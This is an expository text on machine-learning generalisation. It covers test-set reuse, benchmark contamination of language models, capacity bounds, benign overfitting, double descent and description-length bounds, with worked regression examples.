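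Recht and colleagues divided each drop in accuracy into three parts: the effect of adapting models to the old test set, the effect of a difference between the old and new distributions, and sampling error. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error could explain only about one point. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas adapting to the old test set should have made them lose the most, because they came from more rounds of tuning on the same images. Each extra point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

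Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a reason why the new ImageNet images were harder. Recht's team had matched new images to old ones by the share of annotators who agreed with the label. They measured this share with only a few annotators per image, so some new images scored well partly by luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to tossing fair coins ten times each and treating those that land heads every time as two-headed. When 40 annotators looked at each image, average agreement was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this bias left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy unexplained. A small, unnoticed difference in how people selected images therefore accounted for more of the loss than years of reusing the old test set.

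*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that a study of about a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a prediction competition site, also found little overfitting from test set reuse. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which predates that study, had cited Kaggle's public leaderboards as clear evidence of such overfitting. The later study is better evidence than the rebuilt image sets, because the competition organisers already held fresh test data from the same distribution. The worst case of overfitting requires someone to exploit the scores systematically, and *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) stresses that how people use a test set matters as well as how often.

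Ordinary tuning on a test set also seems to do limited harm. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. They repeatedly tried 30 random combinations of training settings, then chose the best either by its test score or by its score on separate validation data. Choosing by test score inflated the results on every benchmark, but usually by less than other sources of noise, such as how the data was randomly split. Rankings barely changed when every model was tuned on the test set. The comparison is unfair when only some models are, and Fregonara and colleagues cite a model that was deliberately tuned this way and reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting drug properties.

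### Test questions in the training data

The reassuring results about test-set reuse do not apply to contamination, which occurs when test items enter the training data. Language models are trained on vast amounts of web text, which may include published benchmarks and their answers.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and then kept writing. The researchers counted another test item as leaked only if the model reproduced its complete question and reference answer, neither of which was in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, and copied a typing error. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did so for 9%.

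When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first place to last. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. The correction is rough because a model might have solved some leaked items without having seen them, and it may have seen others that it did not reproduce.

Models trained further to act as agents show signs of the same problem. In the same study, Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% of 89 original coding tasks but 68.0% after the researchers changed their requirements or starting code. That drop alone could mean the altered tasks were harder. But when the researchers asked the model to list its instructions for a task in musical harmony, it included four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden tests.

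Finding a leaked item does not show how much it raised the score. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured this effect with 2,048 new tasks, each with four possible answers and a right answer that depended on a private fact nobody could work out from the task. For each type of task, one version of a model trained on the facts for half of the tasks and a second version on the facts for the other half, so only one version had trained on the fact for any given task. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, and the gains persisted when Singh reworded the tasks.

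Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, got a different result after rewording. They trained small models on text that included up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, but the gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. The results probably differ because Singh's models needed to retain only a short fact tied to a label, whereas Schaeffer's had to reproduce a whole solution and could solve almost no problems otherwise. A steady score on reworded questions is therefore weak evidence that a model has not seen the test. Problems written after training, with new answers, are a safer check.

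### A guarantee from limited capacity

The second route is to make training error itself trustworthy. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it directly, because the method used the training cases to pick *h*. If a class contains 2^20 rules that guess at random, on average one of them will get all 20 yes-or-no training cases right by luck. That rule has zero training error, but its true risk is one half.

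The solution is to require that training error be close to true risk for every function in the class at once. This is uniform convergence. If it holds, it also holds for whichever function the method picks. For a finite class, the union bound that covered *k* models on a test set gives the result. With *m* training cases and a class of |H| functions, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every function satisfies

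|R(*h*) − E(*h*)| ≤ √(ln(2|H|/δ) / 2*m*).

With 10,000 training cases, δ = 0.05 and 2^20 functions, the bound is about 3 percentage points. With 2^100,000 functions it is 186 points. Two error rates can never differ by more than 100 points, so this bound rules nothing out. A class of that size is still small by modern standards, since a network with only 6,250 parameters of 16 bits each has 2^100,000 possible settings. With 10,000 cases, the bound stays within 5 points only if the class has no more than about 2^66 functions.

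Many functions in an infinite class may give the same labels to a particular sample, so the proof counts distinct labellings instead of functions. The VC dimension *d* limits that number, and the bound on the gap becomes a constant times √((*d* + ln(1/δ))/*m*). For a weighted sum of the ward model's 97 inputs, *d* is 98. If each of the 901,491 training admissions counts as one independent case, the square root is about 0.011, so the guarantee may be useful even with a fairly large constant. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that a class has uniform convergence for every distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

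Uniform convergence justifies a simple learning rule called empirical risk minimisation, which picks the function with the lowest training error. Let ε be the bound, *ĥ* the function that the rule picks and *h** the best function in the class. Then

R(*ĥ*) ≤ E(*ĥ*) + ε ≤ E(*h**) + ε ≤ R(*h**) + 2ε.

With 2^20 functions and 10,000 cases, the rule very probably finds a function within about 6 percentage points of the best one in the class, but even the best one may perform poorly.

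Structural risk minimisation is a form of regularisation that uses the data to help choose the model class. The analyst lists several classes before seeing the data, then picks the model that minimises training error plus a penalty that grows with the capacity of its class. The following example uses 10,000 training cases and splits the permitted 5% chance of failure equally among three classes, which makes each penalty slightly larger than the bound for a single class.

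| Functions in the class | Lowest training error | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^20 | 20% | 3.1 points | 23.1% |
| 2^200 | 11% | 8.5 points | 19.5% |
| 2^2,000 | 2% | 26.4 points | 28.4% |

Empirical risk minimisation over all three classes would pick the function with 2% training error, which comes from the largest class. Structural risk minimisation picks the one with 11%, because it has the lowest guaranteed upper bound on true risk. The function with 2% training error may still predict better, since its true risk could be anywhere up to 28.4%. Testing all three functions on 10,000 held-out cases would estimate each true risk to within about 1.5 percentage points and would probably show which predicts best.

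### Does this justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, one should prefer simpler hypotheses. In 2025, Sterkenburg argued that learning theory supports a version of this principle without assuming that the world is simple. A common objection is that the principle makes sense only under that assumption. A method can have the guarantee described above only if the class of hypotheses it chooses from has limited capacity, and the guarantee is stronger when the capacity is smaller. Anyone who wants the guarantee should therefore use the smallest class that their knowledge of the problem allows.

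The theorem behind this argument holds for every distribution, including those for which every function in the class predicts badly. The training error will then very probably be high too, so people can see that they need another class. The argument does make the substantial assumption that the data are drawn independently from a stable distribution, but it does not assume that the truth is simple.

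The 2026 sequel extends the argument to structural risk minimisation, which penalises larger classes. Sterkenburg considers 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If the best function is in the 25th class, the guarantee for structural risk minimisation allows only a little over half the error that empirical risk minimisation on the largest class would allow. If the best function appears only in the last class, the guarantee allows about 2% more error than without the penalty. Preferring small classes can therefore tighten the guarantee much more than it loosens it. Sterkenburg also argues, informally, that a high training error, or a choice from far down the list, is a warning that the list suits the problem badly.

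The obvious challenge comes from no-free-lunch results, which show that no learning method succeeds on every problem. Suppose there are 20,000 equally likely inputs, and a method sees 10,000 random draws with their labels. On average, about 61% of the inputs never appear in that sample. If coin tosses decided the labels, any method would on average get half of the unseen inputs wrong, and so would err on at least 30% of new cases. There must then be at least one labelling on which the method does that badly on average, even though a method that started with the right function would make no errors.

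The computer scientist Pedro Domingos concluded from no-free-lunch results that simpler hypotheses cannot be more accurate in general, because for every domain that favours them there is another that favours complex ones. He is right about individual hypotheses, but Sterkenburg claims only that when a class of hypotheses is small, training error will be close to true risk. This is compatible with the no-free-lunch results, which show that a small class may contain no good function.

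Sterkenburg reports the philosopher John Norton's objection that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts about the domain. In curve fitting, for example, trying straight lines before quadratics works well only if that order matches the processes probably at work. Norton seems to be right about the order. The theory gives no reason to put lines first, and any other list chosen before seeing the data would have its own guarantees. Background facts determine whether an early class contains a good function, but the guarantee that training error will reveal whether it does holds without them. The argument therefore supports limiting capacity in advance, which is much less than the traditional razor recommends.

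The argument's weakest premise is that one should want a capacity guarantee. A held-out test gives similar assurance about a finished model from any class, without a preference for simplicity. Sterkenburg accepts that when data are plentiful, it may be better to use separate validation data to choose among classes. The capacity guarantee is more valuable when data are too scarce to set many aside, or when someone wants to know before training how far to trust the training error.

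### When there is no guarantee

Low capacity secures a guarantee about performance on new data that holds even in the worst case. If a class has unlimited capacity, then for any sample size there is some data-generating process for which training error could be a very poor guide to performance on new data, but the process at hand may not be one of these. Sterkenburg and colleagues likewise argue that the guarantee requires a class of finite capacity, but that a model can generalise well without the guarantee.

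A bound of 186 points is thus no reason to expect a large error. This calculation cannot show that the model will perform well on new data, but another might, such as a bound based on how far the fitted model can be compressed. A held-out test can also show this. The case for the ward model's boosted trees came from their results at other hospitals, so a capacity bound too loose to be useful would not have weakened it.

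## When a model that fits its data perfectly still predicts well

Some models fit every training case, noise included, and still predict new cases well. Whether a model does this depends on which of the perfectly fitting functions the method picks and on how the inputs vary. Capacity cannot explain it, because a class of functions that can fit anything includes some that predict badly as well as some that predict well. Mathematicians can state the conditions for good prediction precisely for linear regression, but for deep networks they still rely mostly on experiments.

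### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the label of every training image in CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training images in ten classes, with a random one. They then trained several image networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The random labels had no relation to the images, but the networks still fitted almost all of them, and training took only a few times as long.

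The table gives accuracy on test images. Training accuracy was at least 99.8% in every run.

| Network | Parameters | True labels, regularised | True labels, not regularised | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | 89.05% | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 81.22% | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 53.35% | 52.39% | 10.48% |

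Regularisation here means weight decay, which penalises large weights, and for Inception and AlexNet also random cropping of the images. It raised test accuracy by one to five percentage points, but the networks predicted far better than chance without it.

Inception's generalisation gap rose from 14 points to 90 when random labels replaced the true ones, although the model class and training procedure stayed the same. A bound that depends only on capacity must hold for both sets of labels, so it cannot be below 90 points for either. Capacity also does not explain why Inception beat the plain network by 33 points on the true labels, since both could fit random labels perfectly.

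Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with only 2*n* + *d* weights can produce any outputs on *n* distinct cases with *d* inputs each. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is 103,072 weights, a sixteenth of the number in Inception. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, but ordinary training also found such weights in the experiments.

The results on ImageNet, with 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, were similar. A larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels. With true labels and no regularisation, it classified 59.8% of test images correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Regularisation added about 18 points, much more than on CIFAR-10.

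The true labels contain few mistakes, so these runs are weak evidence that networks can fit noise without harm. A better test is another experiment in the same paper, which randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Fitting the noise did some damage, but the networks still learned from the correct labels.

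The 2021 update, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, adds a survey of later work and concludes that a full mathematical account is still missing. It also repeats the finding that a linear method fitted all the training digits in MNIST, a collection of handwritten numerals, and had a test error of only 1.2%. Regularisation did not reduce that error. Deep networks are therefore not the only models that can fit perfectly and predict well, which makes the puzzle easier to study.

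### Double descent

According to older textbooks, test error follows a U-shaped curve as capacity grows. It falls while the model is too simple to capture the pattern in the data, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) examined test error past the interpolation threshold, the point where a model first has enough parameters to fit every training case.

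Researchers converted 10,000 MNIST digits into random wave-shaped features and fitted a weight to each feature. As they added features, up to 10,000, test error fell and then rose in a U shape. With exactly 10,000 features, the model fitted all the training digits but predicted new ones very badly. With more than 10,000, many sets of weights fitted the training digits perfectly, and the researchers used the one with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution. Test error then fell a second time, to below the lowest point of the U, a pattern known as double descent.

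Belkin and colleagues found the same shape in small neural networks. With 4,000 digits and ten output values per digit, the peak came at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. If the number of parameters needed is the number of examples times the number of outputs, a network would need a billion parameters to interpolate ImageNet. The Inception network that fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels had a small fraction of that, probably because getting a label right is easier than matching all 1,000 output values exactly.

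Nakkiran and colleagues then found double descent in modern image networks. As *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) recounts, they trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong. Test error could peak as the networks grew wider or as training went on. They hypothesised that this peak can occur when effective model complexity, the largest sample that the training procedure can fit, is about equal to the number of training cases.

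Wrong labels in the training data affect whether the peak appears. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023), small networks trained on 4,000 correctly labelled digits kept improving as they grew wider, and a clear peak formed only with 10% or 20% wrong labels. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed a peak even without added noise. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) suggests that this is because CIFAR-10 itself has more labelling mistakes. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) found that ResNet18 networks of standard width or wider showed a peak during training only when more than about 2.5% of the labels were random.

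Double descent now looks less relevant to practice than it did in 2019. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that the effect should disappear under common habits such as early stopping, where training ends before the fit is perfect, and that studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally show no peak. Another reason for large language models is probably that they train on far more text than they can memorise, so they never come near the threshold. A November 2026 review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, reports exact results for linear regression and a few related models but no complete theory.

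### One perfect fit that works and one that fails

An example from linear regression shows why a perfect fit can be harmless. Suppose we have 100 training cases in which an outcome *y* equals one input *x* plus noise, and *x* and the noise each have variance 1. The data also include 10,000 weak features unrelated to the outcome. Each has variance 0.0001, so their total variance is *V* = 1. All inputs are independent and normally distributed.

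A linear model with 10,001 coefficients can fit 100 outcomes exactly in infinitely many ways. We use the minimum-norm solution, which gradient descent reaches if it starts with every coefficient at zero. The coefficient on *x*, which we call *w*, has a true value of 1.

Whatever *w* is, the weak features must supply the residual *y* − *wx* in every training case. There are so many of them that each case has its own pattern of weak values, almost unrelated to the pattern of any other case. The cheapest way to supply a residual *r* in one case is to make the weak coefficients proportional to that pattern, which adds about *r*²/*V* to the sum of squared coefficients. The method therefore chooses the *w* that minimises

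*w*² + (1/*V*) Σ(*y*ᵢ − *wx*ᵢ)².

Multiplying this by *V* gives ridge regression, a standard form of regularisation that minimises squared training error plus a penalty on squared coefficients. Here the penalty is *Vw*², and the solution is

*w* = Σ*x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / (Σ*x*ᵢ² + *V*) ≈ 100/(100 + *V*).

For *V* = 1 this is 0.99. The weak features act as a penalty, even though the fit includes no explicit one. *Getting Better from Worse* (2020) proves a general version of this result, and *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) likewise describes noise in the features as an extra ridge term.

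Now consider a new case. Excess error is the expected squared error beyond the noise variance of 1, which no model can avoid. It has two parts:

- The estimate of *w* is slightly off because the training outcomes are noisy. This adds about 1/100 = 0.01, as it would in a regression on *x* alone.
- The weak features add their squared coefficients times the variance of each feature. The squared coefficients sum to about 100/*V* and each variance is *V*/10,000, so this also comes to 0.01.

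The total is 0.02. The model has zero training error and fits all the noise in 100 outcomes, yet it predicts almost as well as possible. The weak features contribute the whole residual on a training case, typically about 1 in size, but only about 0.1 on a new case, where their values don't match those of any training case. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, describe models like this as the sum of a simple part that predicts and a spiky part that fits the noise.

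If the total variance of the weak features rises to 1,000, training error is still zero but *w* falls to 100/1,100, or about 0.09, so the model loses most of the signal. This loss adds 0.826 to the excess error and the weak features add 0.018, for a total of about 0.84. The model is hardly better than a rule that always predicts zero, which has an excess error of 1.

### The peak in the same example

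Both the number of weak features and their total variance matter. In the next table, the total variance is fixed at 1. The model is the ordinary least squares solution below the threshold and the minimum-norm solution above it.

| Weak features | Fits all 100 cases exactly? | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0.01 |
| 9 | No | 0.11 |
| 49 | No | 1.0 |
| 89 | No | 10 |
| 110 | Yes | 10 |
| 200 | Yes | 1.0 |
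| 1,000 | Yes | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | Yes | 0.02 |

When there are exactly as many coefficients as training cases, only one solution fits the data perfectly, so the method must use it even if it is extreme. If two cases have similar inputs but different noise, the coefficients may have to be huge to fit both. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) shows that the largest part of the variance is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of inputs. This value is close to zero when some combination of the inputs barely varies across the training cases. With more features than cases, many solutions fit, so the method can avoid the extreme ones.

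More data can increase the error near the peak. A model with 110 weak features has an excess error of about 0.85 when trained on 50 cases and 10 when trained on 100. The error falls to about 0.12 with 1,000 cases, because the model is then well below the threshold.

The error in the second descent here never falls below 0.01, the error of the regression on *x* alone. The extra features contain no information, so they can at best become harmless. In the experiments with MNIST digits, the extra features helped the model represent the digits, and the largest models did best. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better.

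### Conditions for a harmless fit

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when minimum-norm interpolation is benign for a wide range of input distributions. Rotate the inputs so that they are uncorrelated, and list their variances from largest to smallest as λ₁, λ₂ and so on. After setting aside the *k* largest, two effective ranks describe the rest:

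*r*ₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

*R*ₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

If the remaining variances are all equal, both ranks are simply the number of remaining directions. Unequal variances make them smaller. Let *k** be the smallest *k* for which *r*ₖ is at least some constant times *n*, the number of cases. Interpolation is benign if three ratios all approach zero as *n* grows:

| Ratio | Why it must be small | Value when *V* = 1 |
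|---|---|---|
| *r*₀/*n* | Otherwise the method shrinks the signal too much | 2/100 = 0.02 |
| *k**/*n* | Otherwise there are too many strong directions to estimate | 1/100 = 0.01 |
| *n*/*R* (with *R* taken at *k**) | Otherwise the noise has too few weak directions to spread over | 100/10,000 = 0.01 |

The last two ratios add up to 0.02, which happens to equal the excess error in the example, although the theorem guarantees agreement only up to a constant factor. With *V* = 1,000, *r*₀ is 1,001, ten times the number of cases. *R* is still close to 10,000, so the model still spreads the noise harmlessly, and the failure comes entirely from the lost signal. Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, call this loss "signal bleed", because the coefficient that belongs on one feature leaks into thousands of others.

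When a few strong features hold the signal and many weak ones have equal variance, there is a simpler version. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, state it as

total weak variance ≪ number of cases ≪ number of weak features,

where ≪ means "much smaller than". The example that works has 1 ≪ 100 ≪ 10,000. Raising the total variance to 1,000 breaks the left-hand condition, and cutting the number of weak features to 200 breaks the right-hand one.

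These conditions are demanding. Bartlett and colleagues also considered inputs with infinitely many directions and a fixed list of variances. If the variances fall like 1/*k*^α, with a further logarithmic factor, interpolation is benign only for α = 1 and a narrow choice of that factor. Benign interpolation is much easier to achieve when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the sample size. Muthukumar and colleagues show that a cleverer choice of solution cannot remove the need for many more features than samples. Under mild assumptions, interpolating noisy data with any linear model adds test error of at least the order of the noise variance times *n* divided by the number of features, even if someone chose the model's coefficients with full knowledge of the truth.

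However, the choice of solution can also make predictions worse. In some settings Adam, a very common training algorithm, tends towards the solution whose largest coefficient is as small as possible. Applied to the example with *V* = 1, Barzilai and Shamir's approximation then gives *w* ≈ 0.16 instead of 0.99. Because only the size of the largest coefficient matters, fitting the data with 10,000 small coefficients on the weak features is preferable to using a large coefficient on *x*. The data and the training error are the same as before, but the model predicts badly.

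A preference for few features can also fail. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients concentrates the noise on a few features instead of spreading it out. Earlier results for normally distributed inputs suggested this could be benign. Barzilai and Shamir prove that for other well-behaved inputs, such as features that each equal plus or minus a fixed value, the excess error can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the sample size.

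### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Mallinar and colleagues proposed in 2022 to classify interpolating methods by how their excess error changes as the sample grows. Interpolation is benign if the excess error goes to zero, tempered if it settles at a finite level above zero, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. The worked example, with *V* = 1, can produce all three, depending on how the number of weak features grows relative to the number of cases.

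| Weak features for *n* cases | Excess error, *n* = 100 | *n* = 1,000 | *n* = 10,000 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n*² | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | Benign |
| 2*n* | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Tempered |
| *n* + 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Catastrophic |

Copying the label of the nearest training case is a familiar tempered method. If 10% of the training labels are wrong, it gives the wrong answer for about 10% of new cases, even when the nearest case always belongs to the right class, and more data will not help. Calling a method tempered means only that its error stays finite. If *V* were always ten times the number of cases, and the weak features far outnumbered the cases, the excess error would stay near 0.83, so the method would be nearly worthless even though it is tempered.

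The types describe a trend as the sample size grows, so one model trained on one sample does not strictly belong to any of them. The steady rise in test error in the CIFAR-10 experiment with partly random labels looks more tempered than benign, but the experiment did not vary the sample size. The theorems do not establish which type applies either. Bartlett and colleagues explain that very wide networks behave approximately like linear models, but that the inputs to those models violate an independence assumption in their proof.

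### Does the second descent survive a recount?

A double descent graph plots test error against the number of parameters. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth and colleagues object that this axis mixes two different ways of adding parameters. Belkin's experiment with decision trees first added leaves to a single tree, then averaged more and more full-grown trees. Test error follows a U-shaped or L-shaped curve as leaves are added, and falls steadily as trees are added. Joining the two curves produces the peak. Curth and colleagues were able to move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees earlier. The boosting experiment similarly switched from adding rounds of boosting to averaging several boosted models.

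In linear regression the switch is harder to see, because the experimenter only adds features. Curth and colleagues prove that when there are more features than the *n* cases, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to a two-step procedure. It first summarises the inputs by *n* directions, without using the outcomes, and then fits an ordinary regression to those *n* summaries. Past the threshold, extra features improve the directions but leave the number of fitted coefficients at *n*. The team alternated between adding directions and adding extra features, which produced curves with several peaks, some far from the threshold.

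They then replaced the raw parameter count with the effective number of parameters on new inputs, which measures how strongly noise in the training outcomes affects predictions. The curves for trees, boosting and regression all became U-shaped again.

In the worked example, *V* = 1 and almost all the excess error comes from noise, so the effective number is about 100 times the excess error. It is 1 for the regression on *x* alone, about 1,000 with 110 weak features, and only 2 with 10,000 weak features. On new cases, the model with 10,001 coefficients therefore behaves like a model with two. The error rises in a straight line when plotted against the effective number, with no second descent.

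For trees and boosting, the objection is convincing because the experiments changed the kind of model at the point where the error began to fall. For regression, it is more of an explanation than a refutation, because someone who adds features one at a time will still see the error peak and still get better predictions beyond it. In all three cases, the recount is compatible with benign interpolation and rules out only the idea that more capacity by itself cures overfitting.

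The effective number of parameters cannot replace a test on new data. With 10,000 weak features and *V* = 1,000, it is about 1, the same as for the regression on *x* alone, but the excess error is 0.84 with the weak features and 0.01 for the regression on *x*. Curth and colleagues did not study deep networks, where double descent first attracted attention, so it remains open whether a similar recount would work there.

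### How to tell which case applies

Training error is zero in every case, so it doesn't show whether a model will predict well. A practitioner can instead change the data or the fitting method, retrain, and measure the error on held-out cases. Adding noise to the training outcomes and adding a small ridge penalty are especially informative changes. The table gives their effects in the worked example, which uses 100 training cases throughout.

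| Weak features and total variance | Excess error | Rise after adding noise of variance 1 to the training outcomes | Excess error with a ridge penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 and 1 (benign) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 200 and 1 (tempered) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 110 and 1 (near the threshold) | 10 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 and 1,000 (lost signal) | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.85 |

1. Add noise to the training outcomes only, and leave the held-out outcomes alone. For a classifier, change a known share of the labels at random. If held-out error barely moves, the method is fitting noise harmlessly. If changing 10% of the labels adds about ten points of error, the method is doing no better at resisting noise than copying the nearest case.
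2. Compare the perfect fit with a regularised one, such as a ridge penalty or early stopping, and choose the strength on validation data. A large improvement means that fitting the noise was costly. In the example, a small penalty rescues both the tempered model and the one near the threshold.
3. Train a smaller model and a larger one, and repeat with half the data. If both sizes do better than the original, or if half the data gives a lower error, the model is probably near the interpolation threshold. Predictions that change greatly with a different random sample of training cases suggest the same.
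4. Check how much the predictions vary on held-out cases. In the example with the lost signal, outcomes have a variance of 2 but predictions on new cases have a variance of only about 0.03. The noise test would miss this failure, because a model that ignores the signal can also be insensitive to noise.
5. For linear models, look at the variances of the inputs directly and compare the total weak variance, the number of cases and the number of weak features. For deep networks there is no equivalent calculation, so the retraining tests have to do the work.

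*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) discusses problems with many inputs in which the best ridge penalty is zero or even negative. In the lost-signal example, the weak features already impose a penalty of 1,000 on the coefficient of *x*, so a negative penalty of a few hundred lowers the error, though only from 0.84 to about 0.77. A regression on *x* alone would lower it to 0.01, but that requires knowing which of the 10,001 inputs to keep.

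## Why high-capacity learning can favour good solutions

When a model class can fit any training set, the training data alone cannot determine which function a method returns. The choice also depends on the method's inductive bias, which is its tendency to choose some functions over others that fit the data. The classical remedy for overfitting is a hard bias, which removes functions from the class before training. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) instead recommends a soft bias, which keeps a very large class but favours some functions in it.

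### A large class with a mild preference

Wilson's main example is a polynomial of order 15, which has a coefficient *w*ⱼ for each power *x*^*j*. The method minimises the squared error plus a penalty of 0.0001 × Σ*j*²*w*ⱼ². A coefficient of 1 on *x*² adds 0.0004 to the penalty, while the same coefficient on *x*^15 adds 0.0225, about 56 times as much. The fit therefore uses high powers only where they reduce the squared error by more than they add to the penalty.

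Wilson compared this penalised polynomial with a quadratic and with an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial. The data came from a quadratic, a 15th-order polynomial or a cosine wave. Training sets had between 10 and 100 points, and Wilson drew fresh data 100 times for each size. The quadratic model cannot fit a cosine wave however many points it gets. The unpenalised polynomial has 16 coefficients, so it can fit ten points exactly in infinitely many ways, most of them bad. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the other two models at every sample size on all three problems, even when the data came from a quadratic.

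The polynomial order that an analysis favours depends on how it penalises the coefficients. A well-known textbook concluded that an intermediate order is best, which Wilson attributes to a prior that treats all coefficients alike. With a penalty that grows with the order, the same analysis can favour polynomials of arbitrarily high order.

A soft bias can also replace a constraint that is only roughly true. The properties of a molecule, for example, do not change when it rotates. In work that Wilson cites, networks with a soft bias towards this symmetry often predicted as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and did much better when the data were only approximately symmetric.

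### A bound based on description length

The bound for a finite class in the section on new data divided the permitted chance of failure, δ, equally among the functions. The shares need not be equal. Before seeing any data, give each function *h* a positive weight P(*h*), so that the weights add up to at most 1, and allow *h* a failure chance of P(*h*)δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that R(*h*) exceeds E(*h*) by more than ε on *n* training cases is at most exp(−2*n*ε²). Setting this equal to P(*h*)δ and solving for ε gives

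ε = √((ln(1/P(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*).

The failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every function stays within its own limit, including the one that training selects. The list of functions can be infinite as long as it is countable, so it can include every model that a computer can store.

Description length provides a convenient set of weights. Choose a code in which no description is the beginning of another, and let P(*h*) = 2^−*K*, where *K* is the number of bits that describe *h*. For any such code the weights add up to at most 1. The bound becomes

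R(*h*) ≤ E(*h*) + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*).

For 50,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the limits are:

| Length of description | True risk exceeds training error by at most |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 8 points |
| 10,000 bits | 26 points |
| 100,000 bits | 83 points |
| 26.4 million bits | No guarantee |

The last row is the Inception network from the random-label experiments, with its 1.65 million parameters stored at 16 bits each. The formula doesn't include the parameter count, so if someone could compress that network to 1,000 bits, it would get the same 8 points as any other model with a 1,000-bit description. The guarantee disappears at about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes.

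Unlike a bound based on capacity, a bound based on description length can distinguish a network trained on true labels from the same network trained on random ones. A list of 50,000 random labels in ten classes contains about 166,000 bits, and a model that reproduces the list needs a description about that long. The bound then guarantees nothing, as it should for a model that is wrong on 90% of new examples.

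Such bounds only partly explain benign interpolation, although Wilson argues that they account for it. The description of a model that fits noise has to include the noise. Suppose someone changes 10% of the 50,000 labels to random wrong classes and a network fits them all. It takes about 39,000 bits to record which labels changed and what they became. Even if the rest of the model took no bits to describe, the bound on the generalisation gap would be 52 percentage points. The network's actual gap may be far smaller, and the bound would not explain why.

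PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one function to a probability distribution over functions. If many weight settings predict about equally well, the description can be shorter because it doesn't have to specify just one.

### Guarantees for large networks

A bound is non-vacuous if it guarantees a result better than the worst possible one. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues obtained such a bound for a model with millions of parameters, which puts its CIFAR-10 error at no more than 16.6% with at least 95% probability. For comparison, the regularised Inception network had a measured test error of 11%.

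The simplest way to compute a bound for a language model is to compress its stored weights and use the file size. But the file grows with the number of parameters, even if training has put very little information into them. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe the training process instead of the weights. Their method works as follows:

1. A student model generates numbered batches of training text, using a random number generator with a known seed.
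2. A teacher model, which trains on real data, selects one batch. The selection rule makes the chosen text a random sample from the teacher's own distribution.
3. The student trains on that batch, and the code records only its number.
4. The process repeats. Anyone who has the initial student, the seed and the list of numbers can rerun the training and get exactly the same student.

When the teacher and student models agree, almost any batch works, so specifying the choice takes few bits. The number of bits needed at each step is roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

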